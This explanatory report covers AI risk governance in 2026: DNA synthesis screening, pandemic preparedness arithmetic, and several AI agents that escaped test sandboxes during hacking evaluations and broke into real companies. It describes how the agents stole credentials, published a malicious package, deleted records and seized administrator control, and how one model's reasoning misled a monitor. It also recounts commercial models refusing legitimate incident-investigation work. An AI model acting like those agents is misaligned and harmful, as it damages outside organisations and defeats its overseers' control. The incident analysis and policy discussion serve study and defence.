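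Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes critics who raise other problems. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objects that the policy exempts short pieces of DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it doesn't cover benchtop machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part.

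Congress could extend the rules to every buyer. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would move in that direction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American requirements could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. The experts assumed a legal requirement across major economies in their 0.4% forecast, but no such requirement currently exists.

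Even people who fund screening are unsure how long it will remain effective. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit that wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both figures applied to an order sent to a random supplier, screening would catch about 72% of dangerous orders. An attacker would not choose at random, so Sentinel also wants to make it hard to tell which suppliers are lax. Sentinel says that screening only gene-length orders is not enough on its own, because there are new ways to assemble DNA from short pieces. It adds that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless they are updated. If screening proves less robust than hoped, Sentinel says it will adapt its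 plans, even if that means giving lower priority to measures it has long supported.

### Detection, vaccines and protective equipment

Preparedness measures such as early detection, vaccines and protective equipment mainly reduce deaths once an outbreak has begun. The safeguard forecast covered only safeguards on AI models and DNA orders, so the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% does not include the effects of preparedness. Preparedness would have to prevent about 68% of the deaths in each epidemic to save as many expected lives as that fall would.

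A calculation with Righetti's figures shows how the two kinds of measure combine. It assumes that safeguards remove nine-tenths of the added risk, as the institute's experts believed, and that better preparedness would halve the deaths, which is an invented figure:

| Measures | Yearly chance | Deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.4 million | 14,000 |
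| Safeguards | 0.235% | 1.4 million | 3,300 |
| Preparedness | 1.0% | 0.7 million | 7,000 |
| Both | 0.235% | 0.7 million | 1,600 |

Safeguards save more lives than preparedness in this example, but the table leaves out the benefit of preparedness in a natural pandemic. Gronvall argues for spending more on vaccine development and hospital readiness because they are useful whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

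Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every week, an alarm three weeks earlier means the response begins when an eighth as many people are infected. Protective equipment slows the growth. Suppose each infected person infects two others. One case then leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If masks and other equipment cut transmission by 30%, each person infects 1.4 others, and the tenth round has about 29 new cases. Cutting transmission by more than half would make the outbreak shrink.

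Vaccines take longer to have an effect, so their value depends largely on work done in advance. Suppose an epidemic would kill 1.4 million people evenly over two years, and a vaccine prevents 80% of deaths from the day it becomes available. The epidemic kills 840,000 people if the vaccine arrives after a year and 560,000 if it arrives after six months. The earlier vaccine saves 280,000 more lives, which averages out to 2,800 a year if the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 1.0%, or 420 a year if it is 0.15%. Vaccines already exist for some diseases. Many countries hold stocks of smallpox vaccine, for instance, and Righetti counts this as lowering the risk.

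The largest gains may come from preventing the worst outcomes. Most of the historical estimates that Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. More than half of the average severity therefore comes from these largest epidemics, which might never happen. A plan that works only for a moderate outbreak, such as one that relies on hospitals having spare beds, would not prevent most of the expected deaths.

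Because the institute counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, a fast response that held the toll to 60,000 would also lower the forecast frequency. Preparedness might discourage some attackers too, an idea reflected in the title of the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). The report describes failures in biological monitoring that COVID-19 revealed, and the Belfer Center still considers American outbreak detection too reactive.

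## AI agents that entered outside systems during tests in 2026, and the response

Between 21 July and 18 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their AI agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Developers run these tests to find out how dangerous a model is, so they switch off some of its usual safeguards and rely on a sandbox, a sealed computer environment, to contain it. In all of these cases, the agents reached the open internet.

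### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion in August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and they went online to look for the answers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. According to Elastic, a security software company, the only customer content the agents accessed was test solutions in five datasets. Neither OpenAI's account nor Hugging Face's includes a financial estimate of the damage.

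Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of the activity. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside an internal software service.

OpenAI had at least three warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the software service, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and let testing resume on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet early the next day.

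OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Stopping the test on 27 June would have ended that run two weeks before the intrusion, though a later run might also have led to an intrusion.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion two to five days after it began. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

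Hugging Face credits AI-assisted monitoring with spotting the attack. But its later technical timeline showed that the monitoring had produced alerts during the attack and nothing combined them or raised their priority in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

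Hugging Face's investigators then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The episode shows that safeguards meant to prevent attacks can also slow the response to them. The investigators switched to an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours, and they say it would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and vet such a model before they need it, which takes few resources.

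### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions during exercises in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open in test environments from Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models.

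- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further.
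- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth intrusion in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, a fact missing from the July account.

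In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values or judgement. By September, it had concluded that the models discounted strong evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs of a real target, the model generally continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection and the model's conduct were both causes under the but-for test that AI Incident Database editors use, because correcting either would probably have prevented the harm.

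Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). In a radio interview, Huo described Meta's statement as very brief and vague (*Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, 2026). An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the victim's systems, but this is weak evidence of damage. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

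Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during tests by Irregular. The model stopped each time it identified the company as real, according to a Google executive quoted in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). It retrieved no information, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the intrusions at the end of July but did not think they required public disclosure. Google confirmed them about seven weeks later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had found out.

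Preventing accidental internet access would not have stopped every case that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Who noticed, and who was told

In this table, "not disclosed" marks details missing from the companies' main public accounts and the news reports about them. The companies may have given these details to governments privately.

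| Incident | Who noticed | Time until the developer knew | Victims told | Governments told | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days | 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI not disclosed | Test blocked, affected systems rebuilt, model locked away |
| Anthropic, three incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | From 27 July; two of three reached by 30 July | Not disclosed | Hacking tests stopped on 23 July, monitoring added, new requirements for test partners |
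| Anthropic, January | Anthropic | About 7 months | By September, exact date not disclosed | Not disclosed | Same measures as above |
| Meta, date not disclosed | Irregular alerted affected developers in late July | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Irregular said no issues remained open |
| Google, three incidents in May | Irregular alerted affected developers in late July | 2 to 3 months | Yes, date not disclosed | Not disclosed | Irregular changed its testing processes |

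Where the dates are public, developers told victims quickly once they knew. OpenAI did so on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic did so three days after finding its first three incidents. Most of the delay came earlier, while nobody had noticed the intrusions. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected them, so they could not have replaced their stolen credentials or checked for further damage. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, is the only victim known to have detected an intrusion on its own.

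### What the cluster says about frequency

The four companies disclosed the intrusions within 59 days of each other, but the intrusions with known dates happened between January and July. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search for similar intrusions, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular notified other developers. The timing of the disclosures therefore mostly reflects when people looked, much as the incident database's count rose after a search of Kosovo's press. The disclosures are evidence that such intrusions had been happening for at least six months before the public heard of any, but they are not evidence that intrusions became more common in July.

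Eight of the nine intrusions in the table happened in test environments from one supplier. Counting them as eight independent failures would exaggerate how often test environments fail, since one kind of mistake affected three developers. The victims still experienced eight separate intrusions. The losses were correlated through a shared testing company, rather than through a shared AI model, which is the link people usually expect.

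Anthropic's first review makes it possible to calculate a rate. It covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents involving six runs:

3 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 21 incidents per million runs

6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 43 affected runs per million

The first figure is based on only three incidents, so its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 62 per million, even assuming the incidents were independent, which is doubtful.

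The review, which relied on an AI agent to search the records, also missed a set of runs that included the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and no others as serious. That is about 0.015 affected runs per million transcripts, nearly 3,000 times lower than the first rate.

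The rate is 3,000 times lower because the larger total includes many records of ordinary training and of tests unrelated to hacking, where an intrusion was much less likely, not because the models became that much safer. The most useful exposure figure for predicting intrusions would be the number of hacking tests in which the connection was open by mistake, which the July report doesn't give. If 2,000 of the 141,006 runs were of this kind, the rate of affected runs would be 0.3%, or 3,000 per million.

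Anthropic's later experiments suggest that the risk can be very high when a test is badly set up. In a simulated exercise with a misconfigured environment and no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. If a developer ran 100,000 hacking tests a year and 0.1% of them had this kind of faulty setup, Mythos 5 would cause 80 incidents at those rates and the newer models 30. Checks that removed nine-tenths of the faulty setups would cut Mythos 5's total to 8, so fixing the test environment would prevent more incidents than the improvement in the models. However, the simulation may not predict real behaviour well.

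OpenAI's records are less useful for calculating a rate. The company says it reviewed "millions" of training and test runs. It reported finding nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI, 2026), but it did find a few outside accounts that agents had accessed during other tests. A day before disclosing that intrusion, OpenAI also described a model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The number of known intrusions is best read as a minimum, especially since other developers may not have searched for them.

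### Pauses and faster shutdowns

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym tests after the alert on 19 July, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the intrusion. In August it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

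Despite these repairs, another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

The 35-second shutdown begins only when someone gives the order. Under the plan OpenAI published in August, monitoring software should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after the software first flagged it, and the shutdown would account for about 1% of that time. An hour is long enough to do harm, since Mythos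 5's malicious package was online for about that long, but it is far shorter than the nine days OpenAI took to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.

The new rule also sets an escalation threshold, under which staff who are unsure need a reason to let a test continue. On 27 June, they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The change will probably cause more false alarms, which take up research time.

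All of this depends on software detecting the behaviour. OpenAI says its current monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. Anthropic tested similar monitors on its own incidents and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A separate set of monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A developer that relied on written reasoning alone could miss the agents whose reasoning is most misleading.

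OpenAI and Anthropic also brought in outside investigators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published a report on the OpenAI incident in August. Anthropic gave METR access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks. Such reviews come too late to limit the original damage, but investigators can use them to check a company's account of why the incident happened.

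### The October 2026 guidance

In October, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives voluntary advice to organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The agencies call the systems it covers "super intelligence".

They define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or security measures keeping it within its task or under human oversight, whether or not the event affects anyone outside the organisation. A near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

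This definition does not require harm. OpenAI's agents arguably caused control incidents in May, when they used forbidden internet access, even if no outsider was harmed. A count of control incidents would therefore be higher than a count of incidents in which AI caused real harm. The count of control incidents would also leave out many harmful events, such as fraud with a cloned voice or an attack in which a criminal takes over an agent with hidden instructions, because a person directed the harmful action.

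The definition is harder to apply to the Irregular tests because developers had told the models to attack something, and Anthropic's instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. The agencies' definition includes "implicit" policies, which would probably cover a ban on attacking real companies, but the agencies also advise developers to state the limits of a task clearly.

The ten practices fall into five stages:

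| Stage | Practices | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff and organisational readiness | Restrict what agents can reach and settle in advance who will act |
| Detect | Monitoring; testing and protecting the monitors | Notice unexpected behaviour early and keep the warnings reliable |
| Respond | Keeping and analysing evidence; stopping the activity | Limit the damage and establish what happened |
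| Recover | Checking and strengthening containment before resuming | Avoid restarting with the same weakness |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public | Help victims protect themselves and let others learn from the failure |

Several of the readiness measures address failures from the summer. The agencies advise organisations to run drills, set criteria for judging how serious an incident is, and build ways to stop agents quickly. Such criteria might have changed the decision on 27 June. The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report problems, which would help a victim that traces an attack to a developer's computers. For recovery, they advise checking containment before agents resume work. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July without understanding how the agents had been communicating, and lost control of them again within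 about a day.

There is still no shared way to score how severe an incident is. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own scores and list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, one company might notify the government of an event that another treats as routine.

The main objection to voluntary guidance is that a company can ignore the parts that would embarrass it. Google's silence until September shows how this could happen with public reporting. A developer in the same position today could do the same without breaking any rule in the guidance, though it might have a legal duty to report. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argued in August, after Meta's disclosure, that the country could not wait for a more consequential incident before setting federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. The October guidance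 covers all three but makes no measure compulsory. However, the agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing how organisations carry out the practices, and detailed legal requirements could soon be out of date, which is an argument for the voluntary approach.

There is little evidence so far that the guidance has changed what developers do. OpenAI's plans for severity triggers and rapid shutdown match it closely, as do Anthropic's new requirements for test partners, but both companies announced these measures in August, before the guidance came out. The 35-second figure was released after the guidance, but OpenAI was already developing the shutdown tools. It would be stronger evidence if a developer published the results of a drill, or told victims and the government about its next incident sooner than it did in 2026.

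## Reporting laws, emergency plans and crisis exercises

The October 2026 guidance is voluntary, but the law already requires some incident reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES, the state office that coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires.

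### What California requires

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, according to Counsel Stack's text of the law. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also send reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, though the office only has to review those from developers.

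If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says this lets the state government respond rapidly. That depends on which authority the developer tells, because it need not be Cal OES, and the state's emergency planners could learn of an urgent incident two weeks after a local police force did.

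SB 53 covered few known companies at first. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) reports that, as of 26 January, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers. Only OpenAI was known to be a "large" developer, a category with extra duties such as sending regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The list has probably grown since.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has four categories:

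- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

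*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the deception category allows a report before anyone has been harmed.

OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion, since there were no known injuries and no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The deception category could apply if the agents' improvised message board counts as a way of evading controls, but lawyers could dispute that. In *Governor of California's Executive Order N-9-26 (2026)*, issued in September, Governor Newsom asked for advice on widening the definition to cover "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". This suggests the state doubted that the existing wording was enough.

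Even if the intrusion had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 24 days after it began. The 15-day reporting period starts at discovery, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident, so its 15 days would have started only then.

### Deadlines in Europe and other states

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
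|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches | Voluntary, but a way to meet legal duties that have applied since August 2025 |

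Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act sets the binding duties, and companies can show that they comply by following the Code. Companies that don't sign the Code must show compliance another way. The Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.

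The Code's deadlines are shorter than California's, but a company still has to decide whether an event counts as a serious incident. Gomez and colleagues find that the Act's definition nearly always requires harm to have happened. The partial exception is a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This is hard to apply in a hurry, because an engineer who finds a fault can't easily tell which of those laws it breaches.

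The Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. This might reassure companies that keep quiet because they fear giving evidence to a plaintiff's lawyer, but the Code can't stop the lawyer from using the underlying facts.

### What the reports could add to frequency estimates

California has not yet published any results. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers won't be able to regrade them or check for duplicates.

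*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, describes generating evidence about AI risks as a central aim of the law. Compulsory reporting could reveal failures that never reach the press. But because the definition is so narrow, the first summary might contain very few incidents or none.

A year with no reports would be only weakly reassuring. If reportable incidents happen at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in a year is exp(−λ), which falls below 5% only when λ is above 3. So even if companies noticed and reported every incident, a year with no reports would be compatible with a true rate of up to about three a year. If they reported only half, the limit would be about six. Ten years without a report would lower these limits to about 0.3 and 0.6 a year, but AI systems will have changed a great deal by then.

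A wider definition would produce useful numbers sooner, because less serious incidents are more common. It would also raise the count in the year the definition changed, even if AI had not become more dangerous. Cal OES could keep the yearly counts comparable by also publishing a count under the old definition.

The law doesn't require developers to report how many tests or tasks their models ran, so analysts won't be able to calculate the number of incidents per task. The summaries will also group incidents by when Cal OES reviewed them, so an intrusion from January could appear in the following year's total.

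### An eight-step test for international escalation

A report to one state does not tell other governments that they may need to act. Gomez and colleagues propose a test for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response:

1. Was AI a cause? If not, discard the incident.
2. Do existing rules exclude this field, as many exclude military uses? If so, discard it.
3. Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, even without confirmed harm.
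4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them as a group.
5. What kind of harm has it done, and has the harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it expose a weakness that other developers or countries share?

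A severe incident that needs cooperation across borders also qualifies for escalation. A less serious incident may lead to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. The third step follows the World Health Organization's rule that governments must report even a single case of smallpox.

The researchers then applied the test to ten incidents:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese-linked spies using Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian websites planting false stories in AI training data |
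| Alert | An exposed database of login tokens for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; a school shooting by a user whose violent conversations OpenAI had flagged |

The grouping step matters most for the deepfakes because a test that assessed each image separately would never trigger escalation, even at the peak, when thousands of unconnected users were making about 6,700 images an hour. SB 53 counts the harm from a "single incident" and has no rule for adding up related incidents. European banks already have such a rule for computer failures with the same root cause.

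The deepfake result is less secure than it looks because it depends on combining harm across categories, and the written test has no method for doing that. When Gomez and colleagues applied the severity scale's numerical descriptions, the deepfakes and the chatbot harm reached only level 3 in each category, but they escalated both because they treated the combined harm as severe. Someone who followed the written test literally would escalate three incidents instead of five.

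The exercise also can't show how often the test is right. The researchers chose the incidents and applied the criteria themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. Ten notable cases also provide little evidence of how many false alarms the test would raise among thousands of ordinary incidents.

Some of the excluded incidents would worry an emergency planner. The second step would exclude the Minab school strike if the rules left out military uses, however many children the strike killed. The first step might exclude a biological attack if investigators couldn't yet show that AI had helped. Police and health agencies would still respond to the attack, but other governments might not learn that an AI model needed urgent attention.

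The Hugging Face intrusion would probably pass the third step, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Under this test, OpenAI could have escalated it without waiting for an injury, but only once it realised what had happened. The test relies on developers to notice and report most incidents, and Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have the least incentive to do so.

In other cases, no single developer has the evidence. Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't tell from their own records that they shared a fault in Irregular's test environments. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

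Continuous harm needs a different kind of threshold. Distress among chatbot users has no clear beginning or end, so the test would trigger an alarm either permanently or never. The researchers suggest measuring the normal level and escalating when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Suppose 0.07% of a chatbot's 700 million weekly users normally show signs of serious distress, and the threshold is 0.09%. The alarm would sound if the number of users showing these signs rose from 490,000 to 630,000. But if the user base doubled and the share stayed the same, 980,000 people would show them without setting it off. A health service would want a second threshold based on the number of people.

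The United States has used a simpler scale for cyber incidents since 2016. Its six levels run from 0 (baseline) through low, medium, high and severe to 5 (emergency). Officials grade an incident by its likely effect on matters such as public safety, the economy and national security. Level 3 or above calls for a coordinated federal response. Officials don't need to know whether AI was involved, and they can act on the harm they expect instead of waiting for it. The scale would suit an attack by a runaway AI agent, but it would be much less useful for deepfakes or psychological harm.

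### China's emergency plans for AI

China's National Emergency Response Plan, published in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are considering AI catastrophes as well as faulty software.

In September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, issued more detailed guidelines. They sort incidents involving generative AI services into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. They also adopt the four phases of China's general emergency law, which are preparing for an emergency, watching for early signs, responding and recovering.

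These non-binding guidelines place most of the responsibility on companies that provide AI services. The companies are supposed to prepare for emergencies, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, contain problems quickly, and review their own performance afterwards. China does require many public AI services to undergo security assessments before release, but those mainly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and reliability.

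Much of what the paper describes is still a proposal. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require "frontier safety policies", in which a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards if a model becomes dangerously capable. They also suggest that computing providers watch for AI systems copying themselves, and that companies and agencies hold regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through their response to an imagined crisis. Most of these proposals are meant to prevent emergencies, though the paper calls them emergency preparedness. Zhang and colleagues compare their main interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and they leave open who would take charge in a national AI emergency.

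Advance commitments help only if companies keep them. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Zhang and colleagues treat this reversal as a reason to make such policies compulsory. A survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

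In early 2026, Chinese regulators responded to the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand a user and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators moved quickly to restrict it at state-owned companies and government agencies. This reduced exposure to a known danger, but it didn't test whether the authorities could contain an agent that was already causing widespread damage.

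### Emergency powers in the United States and Britain

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but California is considering stronger powers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), released on 18 November, recommends that companies report more kinds of incident and maintain independently checked plans for shutting down their models. It also recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The legislature would have to pass these recommendations.

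The announcement refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. That is far more than the nine intrusions in the companies' main public accounts, but the announcement doesn't list the incidents, so researchers can't add them to a count.

A shutdown power would make clear that the state can give the order when a company hesitates. It would work best for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. OpenAI says it can now stop a job's output on its own computers within 35 seconds. The power would do little about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A mistaken order could cut off hospitals or businesses that relied on the model, so the state would need a way to judge quickly which uses to exempt.

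Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, could apply to an AI crisis without any special rule. It defines an emergency by the serious damage an event threatens, and it lets ministers make temporary regulations in extreme cases. This broad definition avoids arguments about whether AI was the cause, but officials would still need the technical knowledge to decide which systems to switch off.

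### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

The four groups had 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 people in the fourth group had government experience, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts.

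The exercise began with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

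The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought rapid cooperation with China would be essential. They saw these responses as incompatible, so a wrong guess in the first week could make the right response much harder later.

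They also looked for actions that would help no matter who was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to reach all the companies that made and operated them. They also worried about the effects of a shutdown. In the second half, participants considered countermeasures ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area.

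Participants wanted faster technical analysis, backups for essential services and a prepared channel to China. One group realised that the AI agents might have compromised the communications network it would need to coordinate any of this. Two groups discussed the public's role and couldn't agree. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

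The difficulty of finding the culprit in RAND's scenario turned out to be realistic. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. A reporting law would not have solved the problem in the scenario, because a developer can't report an incident until it knows that its model is involved.

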